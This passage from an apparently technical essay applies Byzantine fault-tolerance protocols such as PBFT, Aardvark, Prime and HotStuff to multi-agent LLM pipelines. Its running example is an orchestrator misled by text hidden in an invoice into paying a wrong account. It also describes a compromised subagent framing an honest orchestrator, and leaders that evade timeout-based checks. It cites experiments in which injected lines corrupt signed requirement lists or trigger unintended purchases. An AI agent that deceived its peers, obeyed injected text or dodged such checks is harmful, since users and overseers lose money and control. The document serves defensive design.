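Preventing equivocation can also reduce the number of replicas that a service needs to tolerate f faulty ones, from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1. Any two groups of replicas large enough to make a decision must have a member in common. If replicas can equivocate, at least one common member must be honest, or the two groups could make conflicting decisions. Without equivocation, any common member is enough, even a faulty one. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of designs for the Tendermint family of protocols, preventing equivocation does not by itself raise the share of faulty replicas that a system can tolerate, and the design that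 achieves 2f + 1 also uses digital signatures. The signatures are needed so that a replica can show others what it received.

Chun and colleagues describe another version that suits payments better. With four replicas, it works fully when one is faulty and remains safe when two are, although it may then stop making progress. They suggest it for high-volume banking, where a delay is better than a wrong answer.

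Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, specify a counter that never gives two messages the same number, never goes backwards and never skips a number. Their MinBFT algorithm uses it to run with 2f + 1 replicas and one fewer communication step than the comparable design by Chun and colleagues. Engineers still use this counter, for example in *T-RBFT* (Gao, Hei and Wang, 2026), a design for blockchains run by a group of known organisations. But, as Veronese and colleagues acknowledge, the whole scheme now depends on nobody tampering with the counter.

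Recent work deals mostly with that dependence. Today's trusted components usually run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to tamper with. Not every machine has one. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Fault Lines*, proved that if m of n replicas have this hardware (m no longer means traitors here), the group can tolerate f faults only if

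f < max(n/3, m/2)

The hardware therefore adds no fault tolerance until more than two-thirds of the replicas have it. A group of ten replicas can tolerate three faults without the hardware, but tolerating a fourth requires it in nine of them. Even a few replicas with the hardware can make the group faster, though, because the others can skip a round of checks when the leader cannot send them conflicting messages.

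The hardware also fails. Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) report in *Pirateship* that attackers have extracted secrets from every major type of trusted execution environment, and that one flaw can affect all machines of the same type at once. Their system first confirms a transaction assuming the hardware works, then audits it in the background with a Byzantine protocol that treats conflicting histories as equivocation. Users can act on the first confirmation or wait for the audit. C could reasonably pay a small bill on the first confirmation but wait for the audit before it sends 40,000.

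Restarts are another weak point. *Chimera* (2026) describes a dilemma for machines that save their state alongside a trusted counter. If the machine advances the counter first and crashes before saving, the mismatch looks the same as an attack and the machine cannot recover. If it saves first, an attacker can save several states under one number and later restore an old one. Developers who pause agents and restore them from saved copies will probably face the same problem.

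An AI pipeline may not need special hardware. Chun and colleagues distinguish a well-meaning owner whose software has been compromised from a malicious owner. An orchestrator misled by text in an invoice is an example of the first case. Its model writes the orders, but they are delivered by an ordinary program that the model usually cannot alter. That program can number and sign the shared statements and refuse to issue two with the same number. This protects C from a misled model, but not from an intruder who controls the server or from another company that runs the orchestrator dishonestly.

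### What B and C have to compare

All of these methods assume that the commander should have sent everyone the same thing. Because subagents divide the work, a difference between their orders proves nothing by itself. The developer has to create something that should be identical, such as a signed statement for each payment:

- payment: 17
- version: 1
- supplier: the name on the invoice
- account: Y
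- amount: 40,000

The orchestrator attaches the same statement to B's order and to C's. B verifies the account in the statement. C checks that its order agrees with the statement, then compares its copy of the statement with B's. If the orchestrator has told B to verify account Y and C to pay account X, either C's order contradicts its statement or the two statements differ.

The wording must be copied exactly. A language model that writes each order afresh will often reword it, and "Pay 40,000 to account Y" and "send Y the 40,000" have different hashes even though they mean the same thing. Ordinary code should therefore fill in the fields and copy them. For a long plan, B and C can compare hashes of the full text instead of the text itself, though each still needs the text to check its own order against the plan.

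A second language model could check whether two differently worded orders agree. It would probably catch many mistakes, but its answer would not be proof to anyone else, and an attacker can look for wordings that fool it. For a task like "look into these five competitors", this may be the best check available.

The orchestrator can still avoid a contradiction by changing the payment number. For example, it can ask B to verify account Y for payment 17 and tell C to pay account X for payment 18. Both statements are genuine and don't conflict. C therefore has to require a statement from B with the same payment number, not just check that B has no statement contradicting C's own. The numbers should also come from A's list of invoices, sent directly to B and C, so that the orchestrator cannot invent a payment.

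B and C also need a channel that the orchestrator does not control, such as direct messages. In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, C could instead read B's order from the list of agents' last task messages, so it would not have to trust B's account. But the list shows only the last message, so the orchestrator could hide an incriminating order by sending B another task.

The developer can instruct B and C to compare statements, but it is better to build the comparison into the payment tool so that it pays only if both statements arrive and match. A tool can also check a signature, which a language model cannot do reliably by reading it.

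### How a compromised B could frame the orchestrator

Comparing orders gives B new power over the payment. Suppose the orchestrator is honest and has named account Y to both subagents, but B is compromised and tries to convince C that the orchestrator is lying.

| What B does | Unsigned statements | Signed statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the orchestrator named account Z | C cannot tell which of them is lying | C ignores the claim, because B has no signed statement to support it |
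| Shows a real statement from last month that names Z | Proves no more than a bare claim | C wrongly blames the orchestrator, unless every payment has a unique number |
| Shows a real statement that the orchestrator has since corrected | Proves no more than a bare claim | C wrongly blames the orchestrator, unless corrections have new version numbers |
| Says that it never received a statement | C cannot tell which of them is at fault | C still cannot tell |

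Anyone who has seen a signed message can copy it and reuse it later, so Lamport and colleagues recommend adding sequence numbers to make every message unique. Version numbers likewise distinguish a correction from the original. Two different accounts for payment 17, version 1, prove that the orchestrator equivocated, while a version 2 that openly replaces version 1 shows only that it revised the instruction.

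Signatures do not help when B claims to have received nothing. *PeerReview* makes each recipient return a signed receipt, so the orchestrator could show that B received the statement. If B refuses to sign a receipt, the other nodes suspect B until it does. C's payment still has to wait, so a compromised B can always cause a delay.

B could also hide text in its report to persuade the orchestrator to send C a different account for the same payment. If the program that delivers orders signs whatever the model writes, B then has genuine proof of equivocation, even though the orchestrator was honest until it read the report. If the program refuses to sign a second order labeled version 1, B can obtain at most an open correction, which goes to both subagents.

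An orchestrator that expects B and C to compare statements will name account X to both. This removes the contradiction, but B can then look up the supplier and find account Y on file.

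## Checking orders against the user's request when the coordinator lies consistently

The orchestrator can explain away the result of B's lookup by saying that the supplier has just changed banks. B and C have compared everything the orchestrator told them and found no conflict. To catch a consistent lie, they have to compare their orders with something the orchestrator did not write, most obviously the user's request.

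Replicated services already let every server check that a request came from the client who supposedly made it, even though one server leads the group. The best-known design of this kind is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT).

### How PBFT handles a request

Most earlier designs for surviving Byzantine faults were too slow to use or depended on messages arriving within a known time. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) presented a design that relies on timing for liveness but not for safety. They used it to build a replicated file system that ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one.

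PBFT needs the usual 3f + 1 replicas, or four to survive one Byzantine fault. One of the four is the leader, and the other three are backups. A request goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** The client signs a message containing the operation it wants and a timestamp, and sends it to the leader.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The leader gives the request a sequence number, say 12, and sends both to the backups. A backup accepts them only if the client's and the leader's signatures are valid and it has not already accepted a different request as number 12 from this leader.
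3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts announces this to all the other replicas. A replica is "prepared" once it has the request, the leader's proposal and matching announcements from two backups (2f), which may include its own.
4. **Commit.** Each prepared replica announces that it is prepared. When a replica has three matching announcements (2f + 1), again counting its own, it carries out the request, after any with lower numbers.
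5. **Reply.** Each replica sends its result directly to the client, who accepts a result once two replicas (f + 1) have sent the same one.

If nobody is faulty, this takes 29 messages: 1 request, 3 pre-prepares, 9 prepares, 12 commits and 4 replies.

The group acts on responses from three of the four replicas because the faulty one may never respond. Any two sets of three replicas share at least one honest member, so a leader that proposes different requests for number 12 cannot get both accepted. The commit step ensures that the decision also survives a change of leader. The client needs only two matching replies because at most one replica is faulty.

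### What a bad leader cannot do

A PBFT leader can delay requests and choose their order. The order can matter, for instance when the last 40,000 in an account can cover only one of two payments. But three features of the design keep the leader from doing much worse.

The client signs each request and every backup checks the signature itself, so the leader cannot invent a request or change the amount. The replicas send their replies straight to the client, so the leader cannot misreport the result. The leader also cannot rerun an old request, because replicas discard any request with an earlier timestamp than the last one they answered for that client. If the leader ignores a request, the client sends it to all the replicas, and the backups can eventually replace the leader.

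All this assumes that the client and the leader are different parties. In most AI pipelines, the orchestrator does both jobs:

| Job | In PBFT | In the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Decides what the work is for | Client | User |
| Writes the exact request | Client | Orchestrator |
| Signs the request | Client | Nobody |
| Decides what happens when | Leader | Orchestrator |
| Checks that the client made the request | Every replica | Nobody |
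| Carries out the request | Every replica | One subagent |
| Collects and compares the results | Client | Orchestrator |

The user says "settle the month's supplier invoices", and the orchestrator writes "pay 40,000 to account X". No signature shows whether the user wanted that payment, so C has nothing to check the order against. C then reports the payment to the orchestrator, which tells the user that all the invoices are settled.

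Replacing C with four copies that run PBFT would not help, because the orchestrator would be their client and its signature on the order would be genuine. The copies would agree to pay account X, and would pay it exactly once and in the right sequence.

### Faulty clients and values the leader chooses

Castro and Liskov acknowledge this limit. PBFT's safety guarantee is only that all honest replicas see the same operations, however many clients are faulty, so a faulty client can still write garbage to a shared file. Their remedy is access control, where the service checks which client is asking and refuses operations that client has no right to perform. They add that a faulty client cannot break a rule the service's operations are designed to preserve.

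The developer could enforce the earlier rule that orchestrators never supply account numbers by having the payment tool accept only a supplier's name and look up the account itself. The orchestrator could still pay the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, so the tool also needs to limit which suppliers it pays and how much.

A PBFT leader also has to fill in some values that the client leaves out. For example, the file system records the time when a file changes, and because the replicas' clocks differ slightly, the leader proposes one time for everyone. The voting steps stop it from giving different times to different replicas, but Castro and Liskov point out that it might lie consistently by sending the same wrong time to all of them. They therefore require replicas to be able to judge the value from the service's state alone, which is the same for all of them.

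Such a check can be weak. In Castro and Liskov's file system, replicas use the leader's time if it is later than every time they have already recorded. Otherwise, they use a time one step past the latest one recorded. This keeps time from running backwards, but the rule as Castro and Liskov describe it would let a leader date a file a hundred years ahead.

"Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance" also describes a stronger method for services that need it. The backups propose values, the leader has to include 2f + 1 of these proposals with the request, and every replica applies the same calculation to them, such as taking the median. If one of three proposals is dishonest, the median still falls within the range of the two honest values.

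Orchestrators constantly fill in missing values. The user in the example named no supplier, account or amount, so the orchestrator provided all three. A median of account numbers would be meaningless, but A, B and C could each look up the account in a different place and accept a number that two of them found. Without separate sources, agreement only ensures that they all use the same input, which may be wrong, as Lamport and colleagues warned about faulty radars in 1982.

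### External validity

Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues (2001), in *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols*, turned this kind of check into a formal requirement called external validity. Ordinary Byzantine agreement guarantees a particular outcome only if all honest nodes propose the same value. When they propose different ones, the group might settle on a value that is illegal for the application. Cachin and colleagues have each node attach a proof π to the value v that it proposes, and they require that:

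an honest node decides v only if Q(v, π) is true

Q is a test from the application that every node knows and can compute quickly. The proof is typically a digital signature, so PBFT's check of the client's signature is such a test. According to *Quick Order Fairness* (2021), adding a test to a leader-based protocol is easy because each node only has to run it on every value the leader proposes.

External validity does not require the value to come from an honest node. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) treats this as a deficiency and describes later work that limits how often a Byzantine node's proposal can be chosen. The deficiency matters less for C, since a correct payment is still correct if a compromised orchestrator proposed it. But when several orders would pass the validity test, a compromised orchestrator can pick the most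 harmful one.

External validity became important with blockchains, where machines called validators agree on which transactions to record. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) explains that honest validators rarely propose identical blocks of transactions. A guarantee that applies only when their blocks are identical would let a faulty validator get transactions with invalid signatures accepted.

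In the paper's mathematical framework, external validity is a trivial requirement, because the nodes could meet it without exchanging any messages by always deciding the same valid value. Real validators cannot do this, because a valid transaction carries a client's signature and no validator can produce one without first receiving it.

A test protects C only if the orchestrator cannot produce a bad order that passes it. Checking that the account number has the right format is useless, because X has the right format. Checking that the user signed a payment to this account is much better, because the orchestrator cannot sign for the user.

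Civit and colleagues also prove that any agreement algorithm with external validity still needs at least f²/32 messages in the worst case if it can reach different decisions in two runs without faults. This bound matters for a blockchain with hundreds of validators but not for a pipeline with four agents.

### Giving subagents the user's own words

The most direct way to restore the client's signature is to have the user's app sign the request and have ordinary code attach the signed request to every order. The orchestrator can then add instructions but cannot change what the user wrote.

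The signature has to cover the user's own words, because signing the orchestrator's summary of them gives much less protection. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested a pipeline in which only the orchestrator reads the request. The orchestrator lists each requirement as an exact quotation from the request, plus a rule that code can check. Code signs the list. Two other agents propose settings, a third merges their proposals into a decision, and code checks the decision against the list.

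In the first test, the requirements were altered on their way from the orchestrator to the other agents. With unsigned requirement lists, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made decisions that broke the user's requirements in 79% of runs. With signed lists it never did, because the code detected the change and stopped. It also completed none of the tasks, so signing preserved safety but not liveness.

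Then they added one false line to the text that the orchestrator read, for example a line withdrawing a requirement. Signing the list no longer prevented bad decisions:

| Model | Bad decisions with signed lists, no attack | With one false line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every bad decision under this attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. Chen and colleagues did not test a compromised orchestrator, but one could influence the list at least as much as the false line did. All three models are small, and the strongest current models may be harder to fool.

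Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the user's text separate from forwarded or retrieved text, so that a line in an invoice cannot be mistaken for part of the request. They also tested automatic checks on the list before signing. The checks blocked every bad decision that the false lines caused, but they also rejected between 11% and 46% of legitimate requests, depending on the model. These results are a best case, because the team wrote some of the checks with those particular false lines in mind.

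Subagents can also use the user's request to catch honest mistakes. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark with no attacker, tests whether agents stay within the authority the user gave. Under its rule, delegating a task may copy or narrow the user's authority but may not create or widen it. Finishing the preparation for an action does not authorise it. If the user wrote "get the invoices ready for payment" and the orchestrator told C to pay them, C could see from the original request that the user had not authorised payment. Chen and colleagues report that reminding agents of the original request at each call reduced unauthorised actions in *MasDrift*.

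The signed request helps less in the original example. C receives the request "settle the month's supplier invoices" with an order to pay 40,000 to account X. C could refuse an order to buy gift cards, but the request names no accounts, so C can't use it to tell whether X or Y is correct. If the user had written "pay the printer 4,000", C could at least have caught the wrong amount.

C also has to keep track of what it has already paid, because an orchestrator could use the same genuine signature to support paying one invoice twice. A PBFT timestamp stops the leader from repeating a request, but that isn't enough here because one request covers many payments.

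### Checking the orchestrator's claims against records

Since the request does not name the account, C still needs its own access to the supplier records to check the number.

An orchestrator also makes claims about events, such as "B has checked this account" or "the user approved the payment". C cannot look those up in the supplier records. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages for this problem. In its main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order and claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. Knowing who sent the message does not help the second agent, because it doubts the sender.

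In Ghosh's design, a separate service called a signer records the agents' tool calls and people's approvals in a log that agents cannot edit. When an agent makes a claim, it attaches the relevant log entries. The receiver checks them and labels the claim proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report can never be labeled proven.

If the orchestrator told C that B had confirmed account X, C would request the log entry of B's lookup. The entry would show account Y, contradicting the claim. If the orchestrator provided no entry, the claim would be unproven, and C could hold the payment.

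Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. It accepted 10 of the lies, while A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712 when used without extra protection. All 10 were claims that had once been true, such as a report that a software test had passed when later changes had made it fail. In the invoice example, this would be a genuine lookup from before the supplier changed banks.

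These results depend on the signer being honest and on the agents being unable to tamper with it. The protocol also cannot prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which entries to attach. For example, the orchestrator could show C an approval but omit the message in which the user withdrew it. Ghosh notes that a compromised agent can still request anything its permissions allow. He limits those permissions by tracing each one back to a person's approval of exact terms, such as an amount and an order number. Agents can narrow these terms when they pass a permission on, but never widen them.

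### Reporting to the user directly

In PBFT, the client compares replies from several replicas. B and C could likewise report to the user without going through the orchestrator. B would report which account is on file, and C would report which account it is about to pay. If B names Y and C names X, the user knows something is wrong.

The reports have to arrive before the payment is made. In PBFT, the replicas reply after they have acted, which is good enough for learning the true result but would not recover the 40,000.

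Two matching reports are also weaker evidence here than in PBFT. PBFT replicas all carry out the same request, so f + 1 matching results include at least one from an honest replica that did the work correctly. B and C do different jobs. If both were honest but copied a wrong account number from the orchestrator, their reports would still match. The developer therefore has to make sure B takes the number from the records.

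The user also has to see the actual payment when approving it. Ghosh gives the example of an agent that names one of its own calls "refund-81-approved". A person's approval of that call doesn't show that they approved a refund, since the call may only have read a file. Similarly, the orchestrator could ask the user "Shall I finish the invoices?" and present the answer to C as approval of account X. The payment tool should therefore prompt the user directly and show the supplier, account and amount that it will use.

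A person who has to approve sixty payments will probably stop reading them carefully, and few people recognise account numbers by sight. It would be better to ask only about large payments and new accounts, and to say plainly when an account differs from the one on file.

### When the request is vague

Suppose the developer has added all of these protections. A fraudster then emails an invoice for 40,000 for work that nobody ordered, and the company's accounting software automatically adds the sender to the supplier records with account X. The orchestrator orders C to pay the invoice. The protections don't catch this wrongful payment because the user did ask the orchestrator to settle the invoices, this invoice is among them, the account matches the records, and all the signatures are genuine.

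Signed purchases have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues cite work by Louck and colleagues on AP2, a protocol in which signed documents authorise AI agents to buy things. Text in a product description led agents to make purchases the user never intended, even though all the signatures were valid.

*On the Validity of Consensus*, by Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), leaves external validity out of its main results, but an appendix outlines how a theory of it might work. In this outline, clients sign transactions and servers only decide the order. A "discovery function" lists every decision the servers could derive from the transactions they have seen. For two transactions, there are four possible decisions: either one alone, or both in either order.

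An equivalent function for the orchestrator would have to list every order that follows from "settle the month's supplier invoices". It would have to determine whether the request covers disputed invoices, duplicates and suppliers the user has never heard of. Nobody knows how to write such a function for ordinary English, so a person or a model has to use judgement.

Using models as judges weakens the guarantee, because external validity assumes that every honest node gets the same, correct answer from the test. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, consider cases where the right answer depends too much on context for any fixed test. In their example, several AI validators review a proposal to let a read-only account make changes to a live system. Each validator proves its identity, signs its vote and sends everyone the same message. They approve the proposal even though it breaks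 a security boundary. Counting signatures and checking for equivocation would not reveal the mistake, because every validator followed the protocol.

The user can do some of the judging in advance. Before C pays anything, A could send its list of invoices directly to the user, who would cross out the ones that look wrong and sign the rest. Ordinary code could then check that each payment matches a line on the signed list. An exact list is also easier to enforce than a general instruction. When Chen and colleagues tested code and a language model on Qwen3-8B's bad decisions, giving both the same information, the code caught 79% and the language model caught 59%. The code missed the rest because the orchestrator had written the lists for those decisions incorrectly, which is a good reason to have A send the invoices and the user approve them.

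This works for invoices because the user can recognise a correct list. It works much less well for "look into these five competitors", where the user delegated the task partly because they don't know what the steps should be. A subagent may still refuse an order it judges to go beyond the request, but the orchestrator can then give the same order to another subagent.

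## Replacing a coordinator that appears faulty

If C refuses to pay account X, the orchestrator still controls the job and can try again, so someone eventually has to replace the orchestrator itself.

Replicated services replace a bad leader through a view change, which gives the group a new leader without losing decisions already made. Preserving those decisions is the hard part. When Castro and Liskov measured their file system's speed, they had specified PBFT's view change and proved it correct but had not yet implemented it.

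### How PBFT changes leaders

PBFT runs in numbered views, each with one leader. Its n replicas are numbered from 0, and the leader of view v is replica v mod n (the remainder after dividing v by n). In a group of four, replica 0 leads view 0, replica 1 leads view 1, and replica 0 leads again in view 4. There is no election because the view number determines the leader.

A view change has five steps:

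1. A backup starts a timer when it receives a valid request. If the timer expires before the backup has carried out the request, it stops taking part in the current view and announces to all the other replicas that it wants the next one.
2. The announcement includes evidence. The backup proves what its latest checkpoint was (a snapshot of the service that 2f + 1 replicas have confirmed, taken every 100 requests or so). For each later request that it had prepared, it also includes the old leader's proposal and 2f matching messages from backups.
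3. The next leader gathers 2f + 1 announcements, including its own. For every number since the latest checkpoint, it proposes again whichever request the announcements show as prepared, taking the one from the most recent view if they differ. If they show none, it proposes an empty request that does nothing.
4. The new leader sends these proposals to the backups, along with the signed announcements. Each backup repeats the calculation and enters the new view only if it gets the same result.
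5. The group votes again on the proposals. Replicas do not carry out a request a second time if they have already done so.

Suppose four replicas have a checkpoint at request 100 and replica 0 is the leader. Replica 0 handles request 101 properly, and replica 1 executes it. Replica 0 then skips number 102, proposes a request as number 103, and stops sending messages. Only replica 2 gets as far as preparing request 103.

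Replicas 1, 2 and 3 time out, and each announces that it is moving to view 1. Replica 1, the next leader, now has the three announcements it needs, including its own. It proposes the same request 101, an empty request 102, and the request 103 that replica 2 prepared. Replicas carry out requests in order, so without the empty request, 103 would wait forever for 102.

Request 101 cannot get lost when the leader changes. Replica 1 carried it out only after three replicas had announced that they were prepared, and at least two of those three were honest. The new leader needs messages from three of the four replicas, so at least one message comes from one of these two honest replicas, which reports request 101 with proof.

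Suppose instead that replica 0 was honest but had lost its connection, and replica 1 is faulty. If replica 1 puts a different request at number 101, its list won't match the one that replicas 2 and 3 calculate from the same announcements, and they will refuse to follow replica 1. Their timers expire again, and replica 2 takes over.

### Suspicion thresholds and timeouts

A replica that suspects the leader cannot replace it alone, because the next leader needs 2f + 1 announcements to take over. If one replica were enough, a faulty one could remove every honest leader in turn.

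A replica joins the view change once f + 1 others have announced one, even if its own timer is still running. At least one of those others must be honest, so faulty replicas can't have made up the suspicion by themselves. In a group of four, the other replicas ignore a single announcement but join after two, and the new leader can start after three. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, call the group of f + 1 a trigger quorum. It prevents needless view changes and keeps the honest replicas together. If each waited for its own timer, they could end up scattered over several views, with too few in any of them to decide anything.

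Honest replicas can still suspect an honest leader when the network is slow. PBFT cannot rule this out because a replica cannot tell a late message from one that was never sent. It therefore increases the time limit whenever a new leader fails. Once a replica has 2f + 1 announcements for a new view, it gives the leader some time T. If that leader fails, the next gets 2T, and the one after that 4T. If T was too short for any honest leader to succeed, the limit eventually becomes long enough.

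Leadership rotates among the replicas in a fixed order, so any f + 1 successive leaders are different replicas and at least one is honest. With ten replicas, three of them faulty, and a T of ten seconds, three faulty leaders in a row could waste 70 seconds (10 + 20 + 40) before an honest one took over.

### What PBFT treats as suspicious

| What the leader does | What the group does |
|---|---|
| Sends nothing | Replaces it when the timers expire |
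| Ignores one client | Starts its timers when that client sends the request to every replica |
| Proposes a request with a forged client signature | Rejects the proposal, and replaces the leader if genuine requests are then late |
| Proposes different requests under one number | Accepts at most one, and replaces the leader if the confusion holds up the work |
| Works slowly but within the timeout | Nothing |
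| Promptly proposes a harmful request with a valid signature | Nothing |

The compromised orchestrator belongs in the last row. It promptly sends a well-formed order to pay account X, so no timer expires. An honest orchestrator that stopped to ask the user about account X would look worse if judged by timeouts.

PBFT can ignore whether a request is harmful because the client is responsible for its requests. An invoice pipeline needs another trigger for replacing its coordinator. The closest precedent is Aardvark, a redesign of PBFT that Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) describe in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*. If an Aardvark leader passes on a request with an invalid client signature, a replica that detects this blacklists the leader and requests a view change without waiting for a timer. The pipeline's developer could treat any failed check the same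 way, for example when an order's account number differs from the supplier record.

### Leaders that stay just within the timeout

A faulty leader can keep its position while doing very little work, as long as it does that work on time. In *Prime*, Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) describe learning this from an attack exercise against Steward, a replication system they had built. Steward passed every test of safety and liveness, but one attack slowed it to 20% of its potential speed. They then worked out that they could have slowed it to about 1%.

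PBFT has the same weakness, because each backup keeps a queue of unfinished requests and times only the first. In a group of four, a faulty leader only has to satisfy two of the three backups, since the third cannot replace it alone. It can wait until just before their timers expire, handle the first request in each of their queues, and repeat. The group then completes two requests per timeout, or one if both queues begin with the same request. With seven servers, PBFT handled almost 850 requests a second under an honest leader and 2 a second under a leader that exploited the default five-second timeout.

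If a backup timed every request in its queue, a sudden burst of a thousand requests would lead it to depose an honest leader that could not process them all in time. The backups have no way of knowing how fast an honest leader would be.

An attacker can also exploit the doubling of the timeout. It floods the network while honest leaders are in charge, so the group keeps replacing them and lengthening the timeout. It stops the flood when a faulty leader's turn comes, and that leader can then use all of the longer timeout. Amir and colleagues point out that PBFT's specification has no way to shorten the timeout again.

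Their own design, Prime, gives the leader a small, fixed amount of work. The other servers distribute the requests among themselves, and the leader only sends regular summaries that put the requests in order. The size of a summary depends on the number of servers, not the number of requests. The servers can therefore use measured network delays to estimate how quickly an honest leader would respond, and suspect one that takes longer. Under attack, Prime still handled about 400 requests a second with seven servers. It may replace some honest leaders with slow connections, because nobody can tell them from faulty leaders that are slow on purpose.

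Aardvark compares each leader with its recent predecessors instead. A leader has to reach 90% of the best throughput from the last n views. After a grace period of five seconds, the requirement rises by 1% at every checkpoint, so even an honest leader eventually falls short and the group moves on. Clement and colleagues measured how many requests per second each system handled when the leader delayed its proposals:

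| Delay added by the leader | PBFT | Aardvark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61,710 | 38,667 |
| 1 millisecond | 5,041 | 38,542 |
| 10 milliseconds | 4,853 | 37,340 |
| 100 milliseconds | 1,097 | 37,903 |

Aardvark is slower without an attack mainly because its clients sign every request. The regular view changes cost less than 3% of its throughput.

Both methods need a fairly stable estimate of how long the leader's work should take, which is hard to get for a language model. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed three models working on the same problems. The slowest model in each round took 15 seconds on average for school arithmetic and 371 seconds for competition mathematics. The slowest model also changed between rounds. On the arithmetic, it was DeepSeek-R1 in half of the rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%. Newer models will have different timings,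 but a system with a one-minute limit that is generous for one task will probably still replace honest orchestrators on another.

### Replacing the leader on a schedule

A group that changes leaders routinely does not have to decide whether the current one is faulty. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) reduced the communication needed to change leaders enough that a group can do it for every proposal.

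Protocols differ in how many signatures, or similar codes that prove who sent a message, replicas must send to replace a leader. In PBFT, the new leader sends each of the n replicas a bundle of 2f + 1 announcements, and each announcement can contain 2f + 1 signatures for a single request, so the total grows in proportion to n³. In HotStuff, each replica sends the new leader only its latest certificate, a compact signature that stands for 2f + 1 votes, and the leader builds on the newest one. The total therefore grows in proportion to n. Doubling the number of replicas multiplies the total by eight in PBFT and by two in HotStuff.

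In exchange, HotStuff needs an extra round of voting. Shortly before a proposal becomes final, replicas "lock" on it and refuse conflicting proposals unless the leader shows them a newer certificate. The extra round ensures that a replica locks only after at least f + 1 honest replicas have received a certificate for the same proposal, so any leader that hears from 2f + 1 replicas will learn about that certificate. Without the extra round, a single honest replica might be locked on a proposal unknown to the new leader, and its refusals could block progress forever.

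Rotating the leader regularly also gives every faulty replica a turn to lead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation-Based Leader Election under Partial Synchrony*, note that a faulty leader can waste its turn by staying silent, without penalty. They choose leaders by how reliably each replica has taken part in past decisions. With 16 servers and common Byzantine faults, this raised throughput by up to 4.2 times. But they explain that such a score can never identify every faulty replica, because a faulty one can behave well until its score is high, while an honest one with a bad connection gets a low score. Similarly, an orchestrator could settle small invoices correctly for eleven months and then divert a large one.

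Rotation is the easiest of these ideas to apply to the invoice pipeline. Ordinary code could start a new orchestrator for every invoice, so that text hidden in one invoice could not affect payments for the others. The orchestrator that read the text could still send a bad order, so C's other checks would remain necessary. Separate orchestrators would also miss problems that a single orchestrator would notice, such as two invoices for the same work.

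### Two designs for language models

Ruan and colleagues built leader replacement into Aegean, a protocol in which several language models solve the same problem, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. A leader collects the answers and sends them back to the models for the next revision.

Aegean's equivalent of a view is a term, which has at most one leader. If the leader becomes unreachable, another agent can run for leader of the next term. Each agent has one vote per term, and a candidate needs a majority. The winner asks the agents for the latest set of answers they received, waits for a majority to reply and continues from the newest set. A leader gives the user an answer only after a majority of agents hold the set it came from. Any two majorities share at least one agent, so the new leader will find that set or a later one.

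Aegean tolerates a minority of agents that crash, lose their connections or never stop reasoning, but it assumes that agents follow the rules exactly until they fail. A leader that altered the answers before passing them on would keep its position, because the other agents have no way to detect the change. Aegean could therefore replace an orchestrator that hangs, but not one that names account X.

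A lying leader could have considerable influence. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, read the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, it changed 64 of its 100 answers on a general knowledge test. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, but false reasoning might sway it just as easily. The main experiments on Aegean measured speed and accuracy, not recovery from a failed leader. Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster than a version that waited for every agent, with accuracy within 2.5 percentage points.

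*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) coordinates agents without a leader. One reason is that each consecutive Byzantine leader adds the delay of another round of slow model calls. The other is that a vote on one leader's proposal can accept a mediocre answer. Suppose seven agents have answers of different quality and the leader's is the fourth best. If agents vote for the leader's answer whenever it is at least as good as their own, the leader and the three agents with worse answers form a majority, and the group accepts that answer over three better ones.

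In Jo's system, DecentLLMs, the user sends the question straight to a group of worker agents, who answer it independently. A separate group of evaluator agents scores each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency and invented facts. The evaluators share their scores and combine them with the geometric median:

s = the point z that minimises ‖z − A₁‖ + ‖z − A₂‖ + … + ‖z − Aₖ‖

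Each A is one evaluator's list of five scores for the answer, k is the number of evaluators, and ‖z − A‖ is the distance between two such lists. The answer with the highest combined score wins, and every evaluator reports it to the user.

With only one criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators score an answer 16, 17 and 18 and two dishonest ones score it 0, the average falls to about 10, but the median is still 16. A dishonest minority can shift the result, but only by a limited amount.

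On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Simulated leader-based systems got 64 when the leader needed two-thirds of the votes and 50 when it needed a majority. This comparison is harsh on the leader-based systems because Jo assumed that the leader always proposed a fairly weak answer that could only just win the vote. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach agreement regardless of how many agents were Byzantine, while the leader-based systems took longer with each additional Byzantine leader. In one example with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer until the number of Byzantine evaluators reached seven.

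The faulty workers in these tests were easy to spot because they inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. Even so, honest evaluators ranked one wrong answer above a correct one. A plausible but false account number would be harder to detect.

DecentLLMs suits answering questions better than taking actions, because nine workers can all answer the same question but should not all pay the same invoice. The developer could still use it for planning. Several agents would each draw up a payment list from the user's request and the invoices, and ordinary code would pay from the winning list. No single orchestrator would then choose the payments, but the system would have to do the planning several times.

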